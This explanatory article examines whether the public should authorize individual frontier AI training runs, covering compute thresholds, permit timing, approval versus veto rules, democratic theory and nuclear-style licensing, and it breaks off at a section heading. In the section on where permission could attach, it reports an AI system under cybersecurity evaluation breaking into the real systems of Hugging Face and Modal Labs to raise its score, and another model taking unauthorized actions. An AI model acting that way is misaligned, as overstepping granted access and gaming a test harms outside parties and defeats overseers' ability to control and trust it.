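# Democratic authorization of individual frontier AI training runs

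## What a training run is and when permission could be required

Democratic authorization of AI training runs is the idea that the public, directly or through a body acting for it, should approve or refuse a very capable AI model before its training begins. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that sets a model's internal numbers. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The few companies that train them largely decide for themselves when to start a run. Four older procedures for deciding on risky projects could be used instead: licensing by a board, an environmental impact review, a citizens' assembly (whose members are chosen by lottery) and a referendum.

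Any body that authorizes training runs would need a clearly defined thing to approve or reject. A nuclear regulator can examine a reactor, a site and a set of drawings. A training run is harder to define because it happens inside a company that already owns or rents the chips, and there is no clear line between the run and the work before and after it.

### Pretraining, post-training and the count of operations

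A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text. They compare the model's prediction for each token (a word or part of one) with the token that follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss, and it falls as the run goes on.

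Post-training covers the later stages. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful, harmless assistant among the things models learn at this stage. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

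The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed. There are two ways to calculate the total. The first multiplies the model's parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, since each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. The second multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9×10^20 operations in a week.

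People disagree about which work to include when counting a training run's computation. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the known regularities between computation and performance come from pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent (14 percent in the largest case they knew), and that developers, including outside firms, fine-tune models so often that nobody could keep the count current. The recitals of the EU's AI Act instead count all work meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The argument that fine-tuning adds little has weakened since 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent for post-training and an expectation that the share will grow.

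### An example run

An invented application makes the quantities concrete. A company wants to pretrain a model on 350,000 chips for 100 days and then post-train it for 60 days. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, pretraining comes to

350,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3×10^27 operations.

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, it costs

350,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $3 ≈ $2.5 billion.

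One A100 would need about 300,000 years for the same work. The 60 days of post-training would add another 1.8×10^27 operations if every chip stayed busy at the same rate. Counting post-training as well as pretraining could therefore increase the measured size of this run by more than half.

Comparing the example run with real ones takes some guesswork because companies rarely publish their totals. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, calculates the total from parameters and data, or from chips and running time, where it can. Otherwise it infers the total from test scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 operations, and Epoch AI estimated that runs were growing roughly fivefold a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an October figure from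 the New York Times of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The example run is about three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's and six times the size of Grok 4's, which puts it a year or so past Grok 4 on Epoch AI's trend.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure includes post-training, as the forum writer backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The example run uses at least thirty times as many operations as those models. Anthropic's next model may be much closer to the example run. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, guesses a figure of 1.5×10^27 operations.

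The example run is less extraordinary as an expense. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Such companies spend some of their money on experiments that never become a product. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies use a lot of computation to find out which training recipes work. Counting only the final run leaves out these experiments.

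### What the law asks above a threshold

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack, as Heim and Koessler explain. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations. It required companies to tell the government about current or planned development of models above the threshold, report how they secured the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

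Neither instrument made a company wait for an answer before starting a run. Under the Biden order, the company behind the example run would have had to notify the government, and could then have started. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), under a newer American order, issued in June 2026, developers may choose to give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. None of these three texts requires permission to train, which is an approval that a company needs before a run begins.

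Basing a permission requirement on the operation count would also rely on that number more than its defenders intend. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and they expect evaluations of the finished model to determine most later decisions. Before a run, there is no finished model. They do allow precautions based on the operation count alone, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary, and refusing permission to train could perhaps count as an extreme case of such a precaution.

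### Where permission could attach

The earliest point at which permission could be required is the data centre. The Biden order set a loose precedent by also requiring reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity, whatever their owners did with them. But a data centre can be used to train one model or twenty, run experiments, or answer customers' questions, so approving it would settle little about any particular model.

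At the start of a run, there is a particular model, at least on paper. The company has settled on its chips and schedule, it can estimate the number of operations, and most of the $2.5 billion is still unspent. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay at this point in an essay, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a run can be postponed at its start, though here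 the company was deciding about its own run.

A body could also approve a run in stages. Developers save copies of the model's numbers, called checkpoints, during training. A permit might cover the first 30 days and then require a new decision. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something similar as a voluntary practice. In Kaplan's summary, each company would adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. But a half-trained model is hard to judge, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think a model's capabilities and tendencies are hardest to determine during training. Waiting for a decision also costs money unless the company can use the chips for something else. At $3 per chip-hour, the example run's chips cost about $25 million a day, even when idle.

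Training is followed by internal deployment, which is use of the model inside the company that made it, and by release to outsiders. AI systems can harm outsiders before release, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. Most other products reach the people they could harm only when they are sold, which is why checks usually happen at release. An AI system undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise its score (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach forced his company to pause its own training. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, in one of which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training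 following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

The break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs arose from testing, which would supply the evidence for a decision to permit release. Requiring permission only for release would therefore come too late to prevent accidents of this kind. The incidents are weaker evidence for requiring permission before training starts, because better isolation of the test machines might have prevented them without anyone having to approve the training. Their most direct lesson is that internal use needs its own rules. They also show that training can stop for weeks in the middle of a race, which makes approval in stages look more practical.

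### Hard cases

Suppose the company splits the example run in two and calls the halves separate runs. Each half is still far above 10^26 operations, and the company would need 31 pieces to get each one below that threshold. Even that many pieces would evade only a law that counts each job separately. Because each piece starts from the weights the previous one produced, the law can instead count every operation that went into the model's present weights. Some operations are still awkward to count. Runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated stretch should count twice, and whether a training technique that yielded no gain should count at all.

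Repeated post-training of an old model is a harder case. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3×10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model, and fine-tuning it with less would have produced only a derivative. If the law counts each round separately, a developer could run ten rounds of 2.9×10^25 operations, or 2.9×10^26 in total, without any round crossing the threshold. Such post-training can improve a model greatly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures that Anthropic published in December. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. A permission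 requirement that applied only to pretraining would miss such improvements. It might even encourage them, since Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which brings its own risks.

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the example run produces the large model, and someone uses its answers to train a small one with 5×10^24 operations. The EU's count includes the operations used to generate those answers. The recital does not mention the operations used to train the large model, which are 600 times as many as those used to train the small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related problem. If a covered model discovers a better architecture, they ask whether a cheap new model with that architecture would also be covered. There is no obvious way to answer this with a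 threshold. A permit is more flexible, because approval of the large run could include conditions on using its outputs to train successors.

Training may also have no formal end. Nesov thinks it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic both already continue pretraining existing models, and future models may learn continuously while people use them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that serving a popular model can take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it, so a legal count that included every operation performed in use would no longer show how much the model had been trained. A permit for a model that keeps training would probably need renewal after a fixed period or a fixed number of further training operations.

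The biggest problem with a fixed compute threshold is that training becomes more efficient. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. If that rate had held from the Biden order of October 2023 to December 2026, results that once took 10^26 operations would now take about 5×10^24, half the EU's threshold. Some gains have come much faster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model that anyone can download, with about 50 times fewer operations. Heim and Koessler expected the link between operations and risk to weaken gradually, which was a reasonable guess in 2024. According to McCandlish in IT之家, a threshold of 10^26 on its own now misses capable models, and reliance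 on it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June.

A lower threshold also has a drawback, because it would cover many more runs. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 became the first to pass 10^26 in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates that about 30 models will have passed that higher threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An office could handle 200 notices, but the public would have much more trouble considering 200 runs separately.

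### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from cases like these that the law should regulate the developer. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The list of such companies changes slowly, is simple enough for legislators without technical training to understand, and leaves out small firms. The proposal is modeled on banking and insurance regulation. American law regulates medicines product by product, which suits an industry where development is slow and a drug already on the market seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. A financial product can become dangerous overnight because the bank behind it has failed at something else, so many financial rules apply to the bank itself.

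They argue in part that inspecting any single model would not reveal some dangers. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a very capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a weak one that does, which would be dangerous if used together. They also argue that if the legal duty began when a model showed a dangerous property, developers would have an incentive not to look for one.

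The most obvious way for a company to evade the rules is to spread its spending over several subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators have long had tests of common control for this, and there are so few firms at the frontier that the attempt would be easy to notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier, and they concede that company-based rules would then not be enough. Magic's results lend this concession some support. After matching DeepSeek's model, Magic scaled up to a run costing about $4 million and outperformed every publicly available open base model on tests of text prediction. The run cost about a 250th of the $1 billion trigger, although the research behind the recipe must have cost a good deal more than the run itself.

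The company-based approach determines which developers must apply for public approval, but not what they must seek approval for. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict developers' duties should be, and mention options ranging from disclosure to nuclear-style supervision. In one arrangement they describe, a covered developer would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether it called that a new model, a change to an old one or a new form of training. This duty could be adapted to require approval instead of a report. The example run would then need approval, as would a tenth round of post-training that the company expected to produce a large jump in capability. Unlike a compute threshold, which requires only a count of operations, this rule would make decision-makers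 depend on the developer's own forecast of the gain.

They also consider a mixed rule that would place a whole company under supervision once it has trained a single model with 10^26 operations. Supervision would then cover everything the company does, including models below that threshold, such as most of the 2026 Claude models.

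## What it means for a public to authorize something

A law can specify which runs or companies need permission without specifying who must give it. Authorization is permission that an act requires, given by a body entitled to refuse it. It is democratic when that body is the public itself, or acts for the public and is accountable to it. If the company behind the example run picked its own panel of approvers, the panel's approval would hardly be the public's.

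"Democratizing AI" often means something other than public authorization, such as making AI cheap and easy for everyone to use. An essay from New Global Politics objects that even if AI's benefits spread widely, someone still has to decide what counts as a social benefit and who gets it.

### Consultation, consent, oversight and opinion polls

In a consultation, a company or an official asks people for their views and then decides. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which many writers on AI still use, places consultation in the middle, among the forms of tokenism, and control over the decision at the top. AI developers rarely go beyond informing and consulting people, according to *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams to design procedures for public participation (Moats and Ganguly, *Bringing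 AI participation down to scale*, 2025). This is far short of letting the public decide whether OpenAI trains its next model.

Individual consent works when each person can refuse for themselves. A patient who declines an operation does not stop anyone else from having it. But if thieves copied the example run's model and used it to attack a hospital's computers, they could harm patients who had never used the model or accepted its terms of service. Nobody can opt out of that risk individually, so one decision has to cover everyone.

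Oversight usually starts once a system is in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such complaints systematically, through a public reporting system like the one for vaccine side effects. That would be useful, but it relies on people noticing harm after it has begun and on the company still being able to undo it.

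An opinion poll is taken before the act, but respondents need not have learned anything about the act, and their answers have no legal effect.

Good results are no substitute for authorization either. Social media platforms gave far more people a way to publish, but many users still questioned the platforms' right to set the rules of public speech. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses this history to distinguish a system's performance from its owners' right to run it. The paper considers a power legitimate if those subject to it widely accept it as rightful. Authorization is a narrower, legal matter. A board could lawfully authorize the example run even if most of the public rejected the board, and a well-liked company could start a run without authorization.

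### Six conditions

An authorization has to come before the run, rest on adequate information, apply to that specific run, allow for refusal, bind the company, and leave someone answerable afterwards.

The timing of authorization matters because there are no weights to steal before pretraining, and halfway through, the money already spent becomes an argument for finishing. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so adequate information for a decision made in advance can only mean the size and purpose of the run, the security around it, test results from earlier models, and honest forecasts that state their uncertainty.

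Approval of AI research in general, or of last year's model, does not cover the example run. A permit would set limits, say 3×10^27 operations of pretraining and 60 days of post-training, and a company would have to apply again to double either.

Participation exercises most often fall short of authorization because they don't let the public refuse. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) argues that real control includes the power to refuse the development of a system, an option that developers often leave out when they invite people to take part. A panel that can choose between two safety plans for the example run but cannot reject the run is only advising on it.

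A chief executive's pledge to obey a public vote does not make the vote binding, because a successor can drop the pledge. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an organization's commitment to follow a decision from its technical and legal ability to bind itself. A statute that made it an offence to train without a permit would take the choice away from the company.

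Being answerable afterwards means people can demand reasons, challenge the decision before someone impartial and get a remedy. This is fairly easy to arrange for a licensing board, because a government can dismiss its members and a court can review its reasons. It is harder for a panel of citizens that dissolves after its vote, and voters in a referendum answer to nobody. In such cases, the duty would have to fall on the officials who prepared the information and enforce the result.

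### Approval and veto

A law can forbid a training run until a public body approves it, or allow the run unless the body vetoes it. The body can stop the run under either rule, but if it reaches no decision, the run can go ahead only under the second.

Suppose a board of 15 decides on the example run, and any decision needs a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes. If the run needs approval, it starts only with ten or more votes in favour. If the run is lawful unless vetoed, stopping it takes ten votes against, so six votes in favour are enough to save it. With six to nine votes in favour, the board is deadlocked, and the run goes ahead under the veto rule but not under the approval rule. Vacant seats, missing documents and lawsuits that delay the vote also hold up the run under the approval rule and let it go ahead under the veto rule.

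Whether a run can proceed if the board doesn't act also changes how each side behaves. A company that needs approval may be paying for idle chips while it waits, so it has an incentive to answer the board's questions quickly. If the board instead has 60 days to veto, the company gains by answering slowly. Opponents of the run have the opposite incentives, since under an approval rule they can block it just by delaying the decision. Some permit laws include deemed approval, which lets a project proceed if the reviewer misses its deadline, so a deadlock has the same result as under a veto rule.

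The better default depends mostly on which mistake is easier to repair. A company can start a wrongly delayed run later, though it may have lost its lead, and patients may have waited longer for a drug the model would have helped to find. But if a wrongly permitted run leads to a catastrophe, no later vote can reverse it. That favours an approval rule for runs that could plausibly do great harm. For the many smaller runs, a veto or no review at all seems enough.

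A bill now before the US Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would adopt the approval rule. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), which reported the bill's announcement on 23 September 2026. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system in which companies would need the department's credentials to work on "advanced" AI, a term the secretary could define and adjust. If the secretary never answered an application, the company could not start. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

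### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues describe six levels between a company that decides alone and a public that decides everything, partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They start from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, that can decide without anyone's approval. They then ask which of five roles have passed from it to a democratic process: informing the decision, specifying it, making it binding, initiating the process, and metagovernance, which means deciding how and when to use such processes.

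| Level | Role added | What it would mean for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company decides alone. |
| L1 | Informing | The company asks a public panel for advice, then decides. |
| L2 | Specifying | The panel writes a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or rejects it by a procedure fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | Binding | The company calls a public vote and cannot overrule the result. |
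| L4 | Initiating | Every run above a set size triggers a binding vote automatically. |
| L5 | Metagovernance | The public also controls which runs need a vote and how the vote works. |

A company survey reaches L1 at most. An advisory citizens' assembly is also at L1, even if its members study the run for weeks, because the levels measure how much power has moved to the public, not how carefully people use it. A binding vote is at L3 if the company chose to hold it and at L4 if a rule, such as a law, requires one for every large run. This difference matters because at L3 a company can avoid an unwelcome result by not holding a vote.

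The quality of a process has to be judged separately from its level. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts on the company's platforms, regularly makes binding decisions and so operates at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform its decisions, which puts them at L1. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a process whose participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative can lock in a bad decision.

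They also think that companies should build their own democratic processes without waiting for governments, because companies have better access to the facts, can move faster than regulators, and operate in many countries. Abiri is more doubtful. He argues that fair procedures can improve how a company uses its power but cannot justify its holding that power. For training runs, Abiri's argument is more convincing. A company that sets up a panel can usually abolish it, and the people at risk never gave the company the authority it is offering to share. Voluntary panels could still help prepare for a later, legally binding system.

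### The argument from imposed risk

It remains to ask why anyone would owe the public a decision on a training run. The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A frontier training run may impose a grave risk on people who did not choose it.
2. Nobody should impose such a risk without the agreement of those people, or of agents who act for them.
3. Existing law does not supply that agreement.
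4. So frontier training runs need public authorization.

Expert opinion gives some support to the claim of grave risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. Even if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5 percent for all 24 and above 10 percent for five. These judgements are about AI as a whole. The risk from any one run must be much smaller, but it might still be grave. If the example run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to the deaths of all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths. Nobody knows whether the true chance is higher or far lower.

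A critic could also argue that harm comes only from using a model, not from training it, so permission could wait until internal deployment. The case for asking before training is that a finished model can be stolen, and its owner has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to use it.

Requiring public agreement is unworkable if it means that everyone must agree. If each person independently has a 99.9 percent chance of saying yes, the chance of unanimity is about 37 percent among 1,000 people and less than 1 in 20,000 among 10,000. No power station or airport could meet that requirement. People also impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, without asking anyone.

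That is why the premise mentions agents and covers only grave risks. Representatives, or a majority in a fair vote, can agree on behalf of a group that will never be unanimous. People who lose such a vote have had an equal say but have not consented to the risk, so the argument works only if an equal say is enough. Ovadya and colleagues make a more cautious claim that avoids the word "consent". They see a stronger moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process when it affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. A training run with a real chance of catastrophe would meet all three conditions.

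### Who counts as affected

Political theorists call the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have an equal part in making it the "all-affected principle." *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, similarly argues that because AI will affect everyone, everyone should have a part in governing it, with lay citizens holding some of the decision-making power.

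No state can satisfy the principle if it is taken literally. A catastrophe caused by the example run would cross borders, and Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. Future people also have a stake but cannot vote. Refusing the run affects people too, including those abroad who would have benefited from the model. No one can list all the affected people in advance, because who is affected depends partly on what the body decides.

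One response is to narrow the all-affected principle to people whom the decision legally compels. This "all-subjected" version suits ordinary legislation but fits training runs badly, because a refusal compels the company, while the people exposed to the risk are not ordered to do anything. A more promising response treats the original principle as an ideal to move toward. A national vote leaves out most of humanity, but it includes far more people than a decision by the company's directors. A country could also appoint an advocate for future generations, agree on common conditions by treaty, or let foreign governments submit evidence. None of this would give outsiders an equal say, so national approval is at best one public's authorization of a risk that others share.

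### Himmelreich's objection

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation would answer no real demand for legitimacy, would duplicate existing institutions, and would use so many resources that it would cause injustices of its own. He also argues that it would lead the public to overlook moral problems and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

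Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct the reasoning behind the first of these charges. Participation takes time and money and may produce worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation could each provide one. Himmelreich denies that AI adds any of these. For instance, a court that uses software to help decide sentences was already coercive before it adopted the software.

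They reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. That sense is probably too broad, since it would make the electricity grid coercive as well. A simpler reply for frontier training is that a chance of catastrophe is a pervasive effect, and one that may not have existed before the company trained its model. This reply works only if the risk is in fact grave, and Himmelreich's objection still applies to ordinary AI products.

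Himmelreich's charge of duplication bears on the premise about existing law. The European and American texts described earlier do not require permission to train, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* finds that vulnerable people have little recourse without stronger mechanisms of accountability. Yet a gap in the law may only show that existing institutions should act. Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A licensing board with open hearings and published reasons, answerable to elected officials, would fit that proposal well. His paper is therefore a stronger objection to assemblies and referendums than to public authorization itself. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also prefers indirect democratic oversight, because direct participation could be slow, expensive and a heavy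 burden on citizens.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask who should choose an AI system's values, which is similar to asking whether a board of experts could authorize training runs without the public. They think the best argument for a democratic choice is that it prevents illegitimate coercion. Defenders of this argument must show that AI can coerce its users, that this would be illegitimate, that a democratic process would fix the problem, and that rule by experts would not. The last step is the hardest when the issue is risk. The usual answer is that experts can estimate the chance of a disaster but have no special authority on how large a chance is worth taking for which benefits. That is plausible, but it supports public control over the acceptable level of risk more clearly than it supports a public vote on each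 training run.

### General rules and single cases

Perhaps the public's representatives should set that level once, in a general law, rather than decide on individual runs. General rules treat companies alike, whereas a vote on one company's run could depend on how popular its chief executive is. Under general rules, a company also knows what is allowed before it commits $2.5 billion. On this view, existing law may already provide the agreement that the argument requires. Elected legislatures know that companies train frontier models, and by not requiring permits they have chosen to allow it.

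A legislature's silence is weak evidence of agreement, especially when a technology changes faster than legislatures act. Even a deliberate decision to leave training unregulated would not be an informed judgement about a particular run. But insisting on such a judgement assumes that individual runs need one, which is the point in dispute.

A permit system partly avoids the choice. The legislature makes a general rule that every run above some size needs approval, lists the criteria, and leaves another body to apply them to each application. But nobody can yet write criteria precise enough to settle each application. If a law required the risk to be "acceptable", whoever decided on the example run would have to judge how much danger is worth accepting. Experts have no special authority to make that judgement, which is the best reason for involving the public in individual cases.

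The public could not consider every run above 10^26 operations, so a law could require a public decision only for large steps, such as a run more than ten times the size of the last one the public approved. If the public had last approved GPT-6 Astra's run, officials could decide on the example run, which is about three times as large. A successor four times the size of the example run would be about twelve times the size of Astra's, so it would go to the public.

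### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement on superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories to the statement.

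The statement would let the public refuse a superintelligence even if every scientist considered it safe. It therefore goes further than one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, suggests when he describes it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement also uses the approval rule, so the prohibition stays in place during a deadlock. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 both Britain and the United States had bills to ban superintelligence. The American bill's permanent ban is stricter than the statement, since the public could lift it only by having Congress change the law.

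The statement does not specify a procedure for establishing buy-in, and the term can mean at least two things. One is that people agree with the project, which the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, seems to have in mind when he complains that AI developers have not asked humanity "if this is OK". Of the four procedures, only a referendum measures agreement across a whole electorate. "Strong" buy-in would then need a numerical threshold, because if 51 percent vote yes on a turnout of 40 percent, only about a fifth of the electorate has agreed. A licensing board or an impact review cannot show such agreement. A citizens' assembly can show what a small informed group thinks, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont and others deny that such a group can decide for everyone else.

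Ovadya and colleagues use "buy-in" to mean accepting a process and its decisions as legitimate, which people can do even if they wanted a different result. Any of the four procedures could have buy-in in this sense. A licensing board with a long and honest record might have more of it than a referendum won by 52 to 48 after a bitter campaign. But such trust takes years to earn, so a new board would have to decide on its first training runs without it.

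The statement's condition also applies to lifting a prohibition, which need only happen once, rather than to each later run. Voters could use a referendum to lift the prohibition and approve a system in which a board decides on individual runs. Until then, someone would have to decide which runs the prohibition covers, and the developers of the example run could not be sure beforehand whether it would produce a superintelligence.

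## Licensing boards

A licence is permission under a statute for a named applicant to do something that the statute otherwise forbids. A holder who breaks its conditions can lose it. A licensing board is a standing body that decides who gets a licence. If Congress set up such a board for frontier training, the company behind the example run would commit an offence by starting without a licence, however good its safety work.

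The obvious American model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. It has up to five commissioners. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC's rules in May 2025, but the procedure the commission had developed by then remains the fullest American example of requiring permission before something dangerous is built.

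### From application to appeal

An application for a reactor describes the design, the site, the security arrangements and what would happen in a range of accidents. The company behind the example run would instead describe its chips, the 3×10^27 operations, the training methods, the protection of the weights, the plan for post-training and the test results of its previous models. It would also have to forecast what the new model will be able to do. The comparison with reactors is weaker here, because engineers can calculate how hot a reactor core will get if the cooling stops, while developers can predict a new model's loss fairly well but not which dangerous abilities it will have.

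Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) question the applicant in writing, run their own calculations and publish a safety evaluation. A separate committee of specialists also reviews the application. The staff of an AI licensing board could check the calculations for the training run, test the company's security by trying to steal the weights of its current model, and repeat the company's safety tests on that model.

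Outsiders can take part in the hearing, which usually takes place before a panel of one lawyer and two technical specialists. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interest the licence may affect can ask for a hearing, but the commission's rules make one hard to get. A petitioner needs standing, which the commission presumes for people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor. The petitioner must also raise at least one specific dispute with the application, backed by facts or expert opinion. Petitioners may not argue that the commission's regulations are too lax or that nuclear power is a bad idea. Those who are admitted, called intervenors, can present evidence and appeal, but Congress forbids the commission to pay their costs.

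A 50-mile rule would make no sense for the example run. A stolen model could do as much harm in another country as next door to the data centre, so living nearby gives nobody a better claim to standing. The statute would have to name the intervenors, which might include state attorneys general, a public advocate with a budget for experts, and any group with enough signatures. The ban on general objections would also do more damage here than in nuclear licensing. Perhaps the best argument against the example run is that no company should take such a risk for such a benefit, and the ban would exclude that as a policy dispute.

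To grant a licence, the NRC has to find that the reactor would not endanger public health and safety or national security. The licence limits how the owner may run the plant. A licence for the example run might require a security test before the first day and safety tests on the checkpoint from day 30. It might also forbid internal deployment until the board had made a second decision. Similarly, under the older of nuclear law's two procedures, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it.

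The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission continues to inspect nuclear plants after licensing them. It keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant and can fine the owner or order a shutdown. Inspectors at an AI company could read the chip logs to check that a training run stayed within its permitted number of operations.

A party that loses before the panel can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, that only parties to the licensing proceeding can seek review in court. Texas had submitted comments opposing a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in the west of the state, and Fasken, a company that owns land there, had tried to intervene and failed, so neither counted as a party. Whoever decides which outsiders may join the hearing therefore largely decides who can go to court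 afterwards.

### How often the commission refuses

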